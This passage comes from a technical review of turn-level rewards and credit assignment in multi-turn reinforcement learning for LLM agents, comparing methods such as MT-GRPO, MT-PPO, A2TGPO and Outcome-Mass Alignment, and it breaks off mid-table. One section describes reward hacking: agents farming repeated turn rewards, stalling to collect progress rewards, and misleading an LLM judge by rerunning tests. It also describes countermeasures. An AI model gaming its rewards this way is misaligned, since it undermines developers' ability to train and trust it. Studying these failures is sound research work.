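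Restoring a state means resetting the environment as well as the transcript. For example, if the assistant changed a booking after turn 3, the developer has to undo that change in the database before restarting from turn 3. This is easy in a simulation but usually impossible with a real customer.

The second proposition shows that text logs alone may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Imagine a hidden fair coin. The log has the same history every time, the agent's action is 1 when the coin shows 1 and 0 when it shows 0, and every attempt succeeds. The log contains no information about the reward for the other action, so at least two different worlds fit it:

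| Coin | Action taken | Reward in the log | Other action's reward, world A | Other action's reward, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 would always succeed and action 0 would succeed half the time, so choosing action 1 has a credit of +½. In world B, action 0 would always succeed and action 1 would succeed half the time, so the credit is −½. Both worlds produce the same log, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Restoring the state, including the coin, and trying the other action would show which world it is.

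Estimates of a turn's effect can be misleading when the log omits something that influenced the choice of action. An agent that chooses from the recorded text alone avoids this problem, but transcripts of human staff have it because a person may notice things that nobody writes down. Matching on partial states can have the same effect. If a shopping agent checks out only when the right item is in its cart, and the matching rule ignores the cart, checking out will look better than it is for an agent with the wrong item.

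Critics and hindsight ratios do not test the alternative action either, so Zhang counts them as proxies, though they can still be useful for training.

### What the methods improve

Higher success rates do not necessarily mean that an agent makes better decisions at each turn. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, examined this with Pass@(K,T), the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds within T turns. The measure comes from earlier work by Zhai and colleagues. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per task, on the slippery grid of Frozen Lake and on BFCL, a test of tool use. The percentages in the headings show how much of the full turn limit the agent could use:

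| Training | Frozen Lake, 25% | Frozen Lake, 100% | BFCL, 25% | BFCL, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 61.6 | 3.0 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 28.7 | 72.4 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| GiGPO | 38.4 | 76.5 | 3.4 | 31.3 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 80.0 | 4.2 | 33.4 |
| GRPO with varied limits | 37.6 | 73.5 | 8.5 | 30.8 |

GRPO clearly helped when the model had plenty of turns, but with few turns the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues then gave both models the same states and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better in only 43% of states in Frozen Lake and 47% in a coding task. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose better in about two thirds of states in both tasks. GRPO had mainly taught the model to recover from errors, which takes extra turns.

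GiGPO and PPO largely corrected this in Frozen Lake, where a state is a position on a small grid and often recurs. They made little difference on BFCL with a tight turn limit, where a simpler change worked better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, told the model what it was, and gave no reward to attempts that ran out of turns. Averaged over four tasks and four limits, this raised GRPO's result from 39.5% to 44.3%, while GiGPO with a fixed limit reached 40.9%. An outcome reward alone can therefore remove some of the waste that turn credit is meant to address.

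The same experiments show why gains from different papers can't be ranked. GiGPO scored 9.7 points higher than GRPO on ALFWorld in Fang, Lin and colleagues' tests. In Zhu, Jin and colleagues' tests, it scored 1.4 points higher on average with a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.5 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Even results for the same model and tasks are hard to compare. With the same model, VETTA reached 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop, while ProxMO reached 94.5% and 76.5%, so each method leads on one task by a point or less. VETTA's averages come from repeated tests of a trained model, so they do not show how much results would vary if training were repeated. The starting points also differ, since an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solves 5.2% of WebShop tasks in VETTA's table and 6.3% in ProxMO's. A fair ranking would need to use the same model, data, optimizer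 and number of attempts, and count the extra turns that branching requires.

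## Turning turn rewards into policy updates

Turn scores affect a model only through the training update. Two systems with the same scores can train a model differently, depending on how they convert the scores into an advantage for every token, limit how far each probability can move, and weight each attempt in the average.

### MT-GRPO: an advantage for each turn

Wei and colleagues, who compared the terminal, delayed and per-turn layouts, adapted GRPO to per-turn rewards under the name MT-GRPO. At each turn before the last, the agent writes $G$ alternative replies from the same history. The code scores each reply and normalizes the $G$ scores as GRPO does, which gives a turn advantage $A^I$. The final rewards give an outcome advantage $A^O$ in the same way. In an attempt of $K$ turns, every token in turn $k$ then gets

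$$\hat{A}_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^I_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^O,$$

where $\alpha$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The sum starts at the current turn, so a turn gets no credit for anything that happened before it.

Suppose that an agent makes a good first search (turn advantage +1) and a poor second one (−1), and then answers correctly (outcome advantage +1). With $\alpha = 0.9$, the three turns get:

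| Turn | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First search | 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Second search | −1 + 0.9 | −0.10 |
| Answer | 1 | 1.00 |

Ordinary GRPO would give all three turns +1. Here, the second search becomes slightly less likely even though the attempt succeeded. The first search also loses 0.9 because of the second. This makes sense if the first search's results led the agent to the poor query, but not if the agent just chose badly.

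### The cost of a fair comparison

The turn advantages are fair because all $G$ replies start from the same history. But each reply leads to a different history, so the agent must write $G$ new replies from each history at the next turn. A full tree over $K$ turns contains $G^{K-1}$ attempts. With eight replies and five turns, that is $8^4$, or 4,096 attempts, compared with eight for GRPO. RTPO avoids this growth by branching from a single recorded attempt. MT-GRPO also requires every attempt in a group to have the same number of turns, even though some questions may need more searches than others.

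An option that takes less compute is to run independent attempts and compare turns by their position, as Chen, Zong and colleagues do in A2TGPO. They use 16 attempts per question, regardless of how many turns each attempt takes. But turns at the same position can start from very different states. If one agent's first search has already raised the probability of the correct answer to 0.9, its second search can add at most 0.1, while the second search of an agent still at 0.2 can add up to 0.8. Comparing the two second searches therefore penalizes the agent that searched well the first time.

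Chen, Zong and colleagues used shared words to measure how similar turns at the same position are. In a trained model, the similarity fell from 0.86 at turn 1 to 0.67 at turn 2 and 0.42 at turn 5. It averaged 0.62 for turns at the same position and 0.38 for turns at different positions, so comparing by position is better than pooling all turns. But the comparison gets less reliable at later turns, and fewer attempts last long enough to be included.

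### MT-PPO: placing rewards on tokens

PPO needs no tree, because its critic provides a baseline at every token. In MT-PPO, Wei and colleagues' version for the per-turn layout, a turn reward $R^I$ or the outcome reward $R^O$ enters the gap between one prediction and the next at the token that holds it:

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} R^O - V_t & \text{at the last token of the attempt,} \\ R^I + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t & \text{at the last token of an earlier turn,} \\ \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t & \text{at every other token.} \end{cases}$$

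In their main experiment, a language model judge scores each search. It gives 0.1 for correct formatting or −0.2 for incorrect formatting, adds 0.3 if the search returned useful information, and subtracts 0.1 for every search made so far, including the current one. A well-formatted, useful search therefore scores 0.3 if it comes first and 0 if it comes fourth.

Suppose that an agent makes two useful searches and a useless one, all well formatted, and then answers correctly. With $\gamma = 1$, as in the experiment, the return from each turn is:

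| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Return, per-turn layout | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Return, delayed layout | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In the delayed layout, the third search's return includes the 0.5 from the first two searches. A perfect critic would subtract this amount if the history determined the earlier scores. But the judge has access to the correct answer and the critic does not, so the critic can only estimate those scores. Its errors add noise to the advantage of every later turn. In the per-turn layout, the return excludes past scores.

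### Experiments with the three layouts

Wei and colleagues tested MT-GRPO on a task with two turns, where the tree needs no more attempts than GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model had to search Wikipedia once and then answer a trivia question. The search earned 0.2 if it ran without an error and another 0.5 if the results contained the answer. The table shows how often each trained model's answer exactly matched an accepted one:

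| Training | Exact matches | Results contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, terminal layout | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, delayed layout | 33.5% | 74% |
| MT-GRPO, per-turn layout | 50.1% | 79% |

The model trained on outcomes alone never completed a search on the validation questions and did worse than two untrained versions of the model, which scored 5% and 16%. The other two models always completed the search. The model trained with MT-GRPO found the answer in its search only slightly more often than the one trained with GRPO and delayed rewards, but it gave the correct answer far more often, so most of its gain must come from the second turn. This is probably because delayed rewards also credit the answer for the search that came before it, whereas MT-GRPO gives the last turn only the outcome advantage.

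For MT-PPO, the agent could take up to four turns per question. Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on seven question-answering datasets. It answered an average of 44.7% correctly, compared with 43.2% for PPO with outcome rewards and 42.9% for PPO with delayed rewards. The paper describes the gains as 3.5% and 4.2%, but these are relative figures, and the gain over outcome rewards is 1.5 percentage points. (The seven scores listed for delayed rewards average 41.9%, not 42.9%.)

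These comparisons don't isolate the timing of the rewards. Wei and colleagues used a published outcome-only model instead of training their own. They also took the delayed-reward result from an earlier paper, where the reward combined checks of retrieval, formatting and the answer and didn't use the judge's scores.

Better formatting may account for some of MT-PPO's gain. MT-PPO followed the required format in 99.9% of attempts, compared with 89.5% for the outcome-only model, and a correct answer can count as wrong if it is badly formatted. MT-PPO's largest gain, 4.2 points, was on a dataset where the outcome-only model followed the format only 81% of the time.

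The training curves give stronger evidence that the per-turn layout is more stable. Over five runs on each of two datasets, MT-PPO learned faster in the first 100 steps and kept improving, while PPO with the other layouts varied widely and sometimes got worse. Removing the penalty for extra searches made the number of turns erratic, and tripling the penalty lowered accuracy.

With PPO, the largest difference between layouts appeared in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. A 3-billion-parameter model that can read images had three turns of up to three moves each to solve puzzles that need at least five moves. It earned 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 0.5 for correct formatting, and lost 0.1 for each step that left the puzzle unsolved. After 300 training steps, the models solved:

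| Algorithm | Terminal | Delayed | Per-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 7.8% | 25.8% | – |
| PPO | 38.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% |

Adding the intermediate rewards raised PPO's success rate by 12.5 points, and giving them at the right turn raised it by another 14.8. The share of moves that had a useful effect rose from 85% with delayed rewards to 99% with per-turn rewards.

### Training turns as separate examples

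Wei and colleagues also split each attempt into single-turn examples, with the history as the prompt and the next reply as the response. Each example had its own reward, and PPO treated it as independent of the others. The average accuracy on the seven datasets fell sharply under every layout:

| Layout | Whole attempts | Separate turns |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 43.2% | 33.5% |
| Delayed | 42.9% | 28.0% |
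| Per-turn | 44.7% | 29.3% |

The models trained on separate turns often earned high intermediate rewards but low outcome rewards. This is expected with per-turn rewards, because a search earns its own score whether or not it helps the agent answer. But the terminal layout, where each example's reward comes from the final outcome, also lost almost 10 points, so ignoring later rewards can't be the whole explanation.

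Storing turns separately is not necessarily harmful. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, trains on separate turns but first calculates their advantages from whole attempts.

### Ratios and clipping for whole turns

Developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts, and clipping limits how far these updates can move the model. PPO and GRPO clip the ratio between each token's new and old probability. MT-GRPO and MT-PPO also clip this ratio for each token, although they assign rewards to turns.

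A2TGPO uses one ratio for the whole turn, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_t = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{L_t}\sum_{j=1}^{L_t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t,j})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{t,j})}\Big),$$

where $L_t$ is the number of tokens in the turn and $y_{t,j}$ is its $j$-th token. Averaging keeps this ratio very close to 1, so the basic limits are also very close, at 0.997 and 1.004.

Suppose a reply of 160 tokens has a positive advantage, and one token has doubled in probability while the rest have not changed. With token ratios and a limit of 1.2, the doubled token gets no further push, but the other 159 still do. The turn ratio is $2^{1/160}$, or about 1.0043, which is over the turn-level limit, so the whole reply gets no further push. If the reply were twice as long, the ratio would be about 1.0022, which is under that limit, and every token would still get a push, including the doubled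 one. Turn-level clipping therefore applies to the reply as a whole, but it can miss a large change to one important token in a long reply, such as the date in a flight search.

A2TGPO also adjusts the limits to the turn's normalized information gain $\hat{g}_t$. It multiplies their distance from 1 by

$$c_t = 1 + 0.3\,\big(2\sigma(\hat{g}_t) - 1\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. For a search whose gain is one standard deviation above average, $c_t$ is about 1.14 and the upper limit rises to 1.0046, so the 160-token reply above would still get a push. For a search one standard deviation below average, the limit falls to 1.0034.

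The adjustment depends on the search's gain, not its advantage. A useful search in a failed attempt can therefore get wider limits even when its overall advantage is negative, which lets training lower its probability further.

On questions that need a single fact, adaptive clipping raised accuracy from 55.8% to 56.4%, about half of A2TGPO's total improvement over IGPO. Results barely changed when Chen, Zong and colleagues replaced 0.3 with values from 0.2 to 0.4. These tests measure the benefit of adapting the limits, not the benefit of using one ratio per turn.

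*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) gives more direct evidence on the choice of unit. Its method, SORL, combines turn ratios with a normalization step that takes effect when clipping does. SORL prevented collapses that occurred with ordinary PPO. The paper attributes these collapses to batches with very large ratios, where the model had changed a lot since it wrote the text. Turn ratios also gave better and more stable results than a single ratio for the whole attempt. In a 50-turn attempt, a single ratio averages a large change in one turn with the changes in the other 49, and clipping then stops the update for either all the turns or none.

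The unit of the advantage can be chosen separately from the unit of the ratio. For example, Turn-PPO, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, uses a critic that predicts once per turn, and advantages from such a critic can be used with either per-token or per-turn ratios.

### How long failures dominate the average

The last step is to average over the batch. A common method adds up the terms for all tokens and divides by the number of tokens, so an attempt with four times as many tokens has four times the weight.

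*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attempts by the same model at the same task in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. One succeeded in 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, and the other failed after 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. The failure has 79.5% of the combined tokens, and therefore 79.5% of the weight. This imbalance is typical because failed attempts on ALFWorld commonly run to the 50-turn limit.

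One consequence is that training can discourage tool calls in general. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) defines tool credit as the advantages of all tokens in tool calls, added up and averaged over a batch. Suppose that a correct attempt has 200 tokens, 50 of them in tool calls, and an advantage of +1. An incorrect attempt has 1,000 tokens, 200 of them in tool calls, and an advantage of −1. If both attempts have equal weight, the tool credit is

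$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\tfrac{50}{200} - \tfrac{200}{1000}\Big) = +0.025.$$

If all tokens have equal weight, it is

$$\frac{50 - 200}{1200} = -0.125.$$

The study calculated both versions for 500 batches from one training run, in which a 3-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems using Python. (The training algorithm is called MT-GRPO but differs from Wei and colleagues' method of that name and gives the final reward to every turn.) Weighting by tokens changed the tool credit from positive to negative in 368 batches and from negative to positive in five, raising the share of batches with negative tool credit from 8% to 81%.

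Retries make the imbalance worse. When the first tool call failed, the model made another call in the next turn 89% of the time, compared with 12% after a successful call. Each retry makes the attempt longer and gives it more weight. If the final answer is wrong, even a retry that fixed the error gets a negative advantage.

The model's accuracy peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500. It kept using tools about as often, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from an average of 69% in the first 200 steps to 48% afterwards. This is consistent with training penalizing good calls along with bad ones. However, the whole run used token weighting, so the recalculated credit does not show whether equal weights would have prevented the decline.

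The study's remedy, TACA, keeps the token weighting. When the average advantage of the tool-call tokens for a problem is negative, TACA adds a constant that raises the average to zero. It also compares attempts with and without tools, and continues to train the model on earlier calls from correct attempts. Together, these changes raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 28.6% to 33.2%. Without the constant, accuracy was 30.3%. Because the constant, unlike a baseline, applies only to tool calls, it favours them whether or not they help.

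### Giving each attempt equal weight

Outcome-Mass Alignment changes the weighting directly in two places, GRPO's baseline and the final average. Many training systems store each turn as a separate example to keep the inputs short, and some then calculate the baseline's mean and standard deviation over turns. In the ALFWorld example, the success would count 14 times and the failure 50 times, for a mean of 0.22 instead of 0.5. Outcome Alignment counts each attempt once. For the final average, Mass Alignment averages the tokens within each attempt and then averages the attempts.

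Making only one of these changes can be worse than making neither. The table multiplies each attempt's advantage by its weight in the ALFWorld example, and shows the success rates from the experiments with 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models:

| Change | Successful attempt | Failed attempt | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.39 | −0.42 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Baseline only | +0.21 | −0.79 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
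| Average only | +0.94 | −0.26 | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Both | +0.50 | −0.50 | 82.8% | 81.2% |

Without either change, the two distortions nearly cancel. Counting the failure 50 times lowers the baseline mean, which increases the success's advantage and brings the failure's closer to zero. This offsets most of the failure's extra weight in the average. Correcting only the baseline removes the offset, so the long failure dominates the update.

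Each main result comes from one training run. In two further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, making both changes raised the average success rate from 70.3% to 86.3%, and changing only the baseline lowered it to 66.8%.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a different task, training a 9-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. The system divided each attempt into 2.4 training examples on average, partly for trivial reasons. For instance, the model may write "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", but the software may later split the word into "hav" and "ing". The histories then no longer match token for token, so the system has to start a new example. The validation reward reached 35.0% with neither the baseline nor the average corrected, 33.1% with only the baseline corrected, and 38.2% with both corrected. The paper also reports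 that averaging over tokens could make training unstable later in a run, when a batch contained many long failures.

Equal weights help less when failures are not much longer than successes. On WebShop, where the lengths are similar, Outcome-Mass Alignment raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger model's from 64.8% to 57.0%. Combining it with GiGPO on ALFWorld also produced a small gain, from 88.3% to 89.8%.

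Equal weighting also has a theoretical drawback. The policy gradient is a sum over all turns, so longer attempts should count for more, and dividing by length changes the training objective. In the ALFWorld example, each token of the failure would get about a quarter of the weight of a token in the success, which weakens the penalty for each mistake in a long failure. Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues describe AsyncWebRL, which deliberately makes an attempt's weight proportional to its number of turns. This strengthens the penalty on long failures and encourages the agent to finish sooner.

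## How turn rewards mislead agents and how they are corrected

Even a correct training update produces the wrong behaviour if the turn rewards favour it. The simplest example is farming, in which an agent collects the same turn reward repeatedly instead of finishing its task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which an agent circled a small area to pick up the same items and never finished the race.

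Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that an agent could do the same on a website if it earned a reward for each form field it filled. Suppose that a form has five fields and the agent has 40 turns. Each filled field earns 0.1, and submitting the form earns 1 and ends the episode:

| Behaviour | Turns | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the five fields and submit | 6 | 1.5 |
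| Refill fields until the turns run out | 40 | 4.0 |
| Refill fields for 39 turns, then submit | 40 | 4.9 |

Refilling fields earns more than submitting immediately whenever $rN > B$, where $r$ is the repeated reward, $N$ is the number of turns left and $B$ is the reward for finishing. In this example, that is whenever more than ten turns remain. The last row has the highest total, but an agent that mostly refills fields may rarely try to submit, and so may never learn to.

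Capping the total reward for tool calls limits how much an agent can gain from unnecessary ones. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 0.1 per valid tool call, up to a total of 1, plus 1 for success or −1 for failure. Apart from a small formatting bonus, a failed attempt therefore earns at most 0 and a successful one at least 1. The agent can still raise its total by making up to ten pointless calls.

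An agent can also farm rewards by waiting. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to inspect a series of images, store what they found and answer a question. A program tracked the share of subgoals the agent had reached. Suppose the answer is the last of five subgoals and the reward at each step equals the current share. An agent that reaches the first four immediately and then waits until step 10 receives 0.8 ten times, for a total of 8. An agent that progresses steadily and answers at step 10 receives 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1, or 5.5. If training rewards only changes in the share, the agent that waits receives a total of 0.8, while the one that answers receives 1.

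In a test of 500 tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model completed 25.8% after training that rewarded changes in progress, 23.8% after training without a progress reward, and 22.6% after training that rewarded every step according to current progress. Rewarding current progress led to only six fewer completed tasks than using no progress reward.

Turn rewards can also mislead without any repetition. Verma trained a search agent on the sum of an answer score, a bonus for basing the answer on search results, and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma concludes that the agent learned to look busy. But by then the agent was making only about one search per question, so it may have learned to avoid the search penalties instead.

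### An airline agent with graded turn rewards

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues trained agents on τ-bench's airline tasks. They compared each tool call with a list of correct ones and sorted the turns into tiers. A turn with only a message earned 0 and a duplicate call earned −0.2, so the reward already discouraged simple attempts to collect reward through extra messages or repeated calls.

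To see which tiers distinguished success from failure, they analysed 5,952 attempts. The table shows how often each tier occurred, its original reward and its reward after calibration:

| Turn | Passing attempts | Failing attempts | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a correct call | 68.4% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right tool, partly right arguments | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0.5–0.99 | 0.5 or more |
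| Read-only lookup | 50.1% | 50.0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Failed call | 12.0% | 88.0% | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The percentages in three rows add up to about 100, which suggests that the table mixes two kinds of frequency. Either way, lookups are about equally common in passing and failing attempts, so a reward of 0.3 for them does little to distinguish passing attempts from failing ones.

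### When the turn and the outcome disagree

Modecrua and colleagues used a version of MT-GRPO that compares turn rewards at the same position in four independent attempts. It then adds the outcome advantage. If two of the four attempts succeed, each failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.87. The average turn advantage of a lookup was only +0.05. Ignoring later turns, a lookup in a failed attempt therefore gets

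$$0.05 - 0.87 = -0.82.$$

The reward for this lookup was meant to encourage it, but training makes it less likely. Adding the outcome term changed the advantage of lookups, averaged over the data, from +0.05 to −0.65, and that of partly correct calls from +0.11 to −0.11.

This conflict may be harmless. The same lookup in a successful attempt gets 0.05 + 0.87 = +0.92, so the outcome terms cancel if lookups are equally common in successful and failed attempts. The average of −0.65 is hard to reconcile with the table's nearly equal frequencies, unless failed attempts contained many more lookups each.

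### Calibrating the rewards

Modecrua and colleagues then adjusted the rewards with a procedure they call Iterative Reward Calibration:

1. Run the current model and record which attempts succeed.
2. Assign each turn to a tier by comparing its tool call with the correct calls.
3. For each tier, calculate the correlation between its presence in an attempt and success.
4. Set the tier's reward to a constant times this correlation, or to 0 if the correlation is negligible.
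5. Normalize the rewards within each group, add the weighted outcome advantage, and check that each tier's average advantage has the intended sign.
6. Repeat until all the signs are right and the average turn reward correlates well enough with success.

Two or three rounds were enough. If half of the attempts succeed and the table's percentages are frequencies, the correlation is about 0.70 for exact matches and 0.001 for lookups. The rule would therefore remove the reward for lookups. But the researchers did not follow it strictly, and left the reward for failed calls at −0.1 even though those calls were strongly associated with failure.

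A correlation near zero does not make lookups unnecessary, so removing their reward is safe only if the model already makes them without it.

### What the airline results show

Modecrua and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with four trials per task:

| Training | Steps | Trials passed | Tasks passed in all four trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.0% | – |
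| GRPO, outcome reward | 480 | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| MT-GRPO, outcome reward | 60 | 68.0% | 44.0% |
| MT-GRPO, original turn rewards | 187 | 54.0% | 28.0% |
| Original turn rewards, weaker outcome term | 251 | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | – | 69.5% | 53.0% |

The original turn rewards did 14 points worse than the outcome reward with MT-GRPO, and worse than no training. But Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of that gap to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and was three times as high in the outcome-only run. They attribute another 25% to turn rewards that spread the gradient over uninformative turns, and the remaining 5%, or 0.7 points, to conflicts between turn and outcome advantages.

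The two outcome-only runs are another reason for caution. Under the paper's formula, MT-GRPO without turn rewards gives every turn the outcome advantage, exactly as GRPO does, yet the two runs finished 14 points apart. Unless the code differs from the formula, other training choices mattered as much as the switch to turn rewards.

The advantage of calibration over the outcome reward is also small. With 200 trials, 69.5% is 139 successes and 68.0% is 136. (The 53.0% in the last column is 26.5 of 50 tasks, so it can't be a simple count from one evaluation.)

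Two runs of a 4-billion-parameter model allow a closer comparison because they used the same learning rate, penalty for drifting from the original model and number of steps (60). The model passed 63.8% of trials before training, 64.6% after training with the outcome reward and 62.0% after training with calibrated turn rewards. A later calibrated run reached 68.0%, but it lasted 430 steps and used a different prompt and a different method for comparing arguments. The experiments do not cleanly isolate reward design, so they leave open whether calibrated turn rewards beat a well-tuned outcome reward.

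### Paying turn rewards only after success

One remedy is a gate, which withholds turn rewards unless the attempt succeeds. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, used one to train a model that compares two long answers and can search for evidence before choosing the better one. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{outcome}} > 0] \cdot 0.5\,R_{\text{tool}},$$

where $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards the right choice of tools. A correct judgment with good tool use earns 1.5, while a wrong judgment earns no tool reward.

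When Hu and colleagues removed the gate, the model searched too much in both training and testing. Without the tool reward, it avoided the tools and guessed from memory. Doubling the weight of the tool reward made no significant difference as long as the gate remained.

This task suits a gate unusually well because a random guess between two answers is right half the time, so about 97% of groups of five guesses would contain at least one success. In the earlier example of a 40-turn task, most groups contain no success. A gate would withhold every turn reward in those groups and usually leave them with no signal.

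Verma used a gate that opens gradually, multiplying the other rewards by $F\sigma(F)$, where $F$ measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for no overlap, 0.17 for an overlap of 0.3 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so partly correct answers still provide a signal. The gate also multiplies the penalties, so an agent with a completely wrong answer is not penalized for repeating searches. For web tasks, Verma recommends keeping penalties for loops, unsafe actions and malformed calls outside the gate.

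A gate also does not stop agents from farming rewards in successful attempts. *LexiHorizon* (2026) multiplies the answer reward by a search bonus of 0.005 per tool call, up to 0.15, and adds the result to the answer reward. If a correct answer earns 1, an agent that needs 10 calls gets 1.05, but it could get 1.15 by making 20 more. In *FrameThinker* (2025), a reward for taking more turns while examining a video first raised the number of turns and then caused training to collapse around step 270. With a conditional version of the reward, training collapsed earlier, around step 170.

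### Using penalties without bonuses

An agent can't accumulate reward by repeating actions if the turn reward is never positive. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses such rewards for low-level checks on agents that fix software and work in a terminal. It also divides each attempt into stages, such as finding a bug or testing a fix, and rewards stages that meet their goals. A language model judged whether some of these goals were met, and an agent could mislead it by running the same test repeatedly. The researchers therefore wrote programs to detect repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar tricks.

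Each attempt scores 1 for success or −1 for failure. A stage adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. If a check detects a trick, that step's reward becomes −1, or stays lower if it was lower already:

| Attempt | Stage goal met | Stage goal missed | Trick, goal met | Trick, goal missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Failed | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |

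Any honest step in a successful attempt therefore receives a higher reward than any step in a failed one. A repeated command receives no extra penalty if both the stage and the attempt fail.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without these penalties. The model trained with them fixed 56.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 49.4% for the one trained without them. Repeated commands rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level without the penalties and almost disappeared with them.

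Penalties show the agent what to avoid but not how to make progress. An agent trained on penalties alone could avoid all of them by doing nothing, so it needs a positive reward from another source. The checks also cover only the tricks that developers have anticipated.

### Paying for verified progress

Paying for changes in a verified state lets failed attempts keep credit for useful work without rewarding repetition. In the method that Chen, Qin and colleagues tested, the reward for action $t$ is

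$$r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} - \frac{e_t}{n},$$

where $\Phi_t$ measures progress, $n$ is the number of subgoals and $e_t$ is 1 if the action is an error. Unlike strict potential-based shaping, the method does not subtract the final progress, so an unfinished attempt can keep up to $1 - 1/n$.

Replacing the outcome reward with this one, while keeping the same kind of update, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's completion rate on 200 tasks from 53.5% to 60.0%. This reward requires a separate list of subgoals for each task and a program that can verify them. Chen, Qin and colleagues could build these lists automatically because their images already had annotations, but a conversation with a customer may have no comparable record of progress.

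The reward can also discourage an uncertain agent from answering. A correct answer adds $1/n$ and a wrong one subtracts $1/n$, so with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected gain is

$$\frac{p - (1-p)}{n} = \frac{2p-1}{n}.$$

If running out of turns costs nothing, an agent with less than a 50% chance of being right does better by not answering.

Discounting later rewards can discourage delay, but it also penalizes useful turns. In *ProCredit* (2026), which rewards agents for passing progress checks, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the value of all later rewards by 5% with each extra turn. Models trained this way took fewer turns but became less accurate on medium and hard tasks.

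### Weakening the outcome term

Modecrua and colleagues also tried to reduce the conflict between turn and outcome advantages by changing the formula:

$$\hat{A}_k = \mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_{l=k}^{K-1} 0.9^{\,l-k}\, r_l + 0.9^{\,K-k}\, o\Big) + 0.3\,A^O.$$

Here $r_l$ is a turn reward, $o$ is the outcome reward, $A^O$ is the outcome advantage, and "norm" means comparison within the group. The separate outcome term for a failed attempt shrinks in magnitude from −0.87 to −0.26. The outcome also has less weight at early turns, at 0.12 when it is 20 turns away.

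On the recorded attempts, the new formula removed both sign conflicts. But it also weakened the outcome term, which makes sense only if the turn rewards are good. In these attempts, the correlation between a turn's advantage and success fell from 0.84 to 0.49, so bad turn rewards had more influence. When the researchers trained the 30-billion-parameter model with the new formula and the original turn rewards, it passed 56.5% of trials, still below the 58.0% it had achieved before training.

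### When to use only the outcome reward

An outcome reward is the better choice if the model succeeds often enough to produce groups with mixed results and if developers can check success more reliably than progress. In the airline study, about 56% of training attempts succeeded. At that rate, if all tasks were equally hard, about 86% of groups of four would contain both successes and failures. In SpeechGym, the outcome reward varied within only 16% of groups, so the case for turn rewards was much stronger.

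*MUA-RL* uses an outcome reward of 0 or 1 for agents that talk to users and call tools. Different conversations that reach the same correct result get the same reward, and the agent gets no reward for correct formatting or successful calls alone. This leaves the agent fewer rewards to exploit, though it can still exploit flaws in the final check.

More frequent rewards do not reliably help. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* compared three reward frequencies in a text-based game, where the untrained model had a score of 0.29:

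| Reward frequency | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 0.41 | 0.35 |
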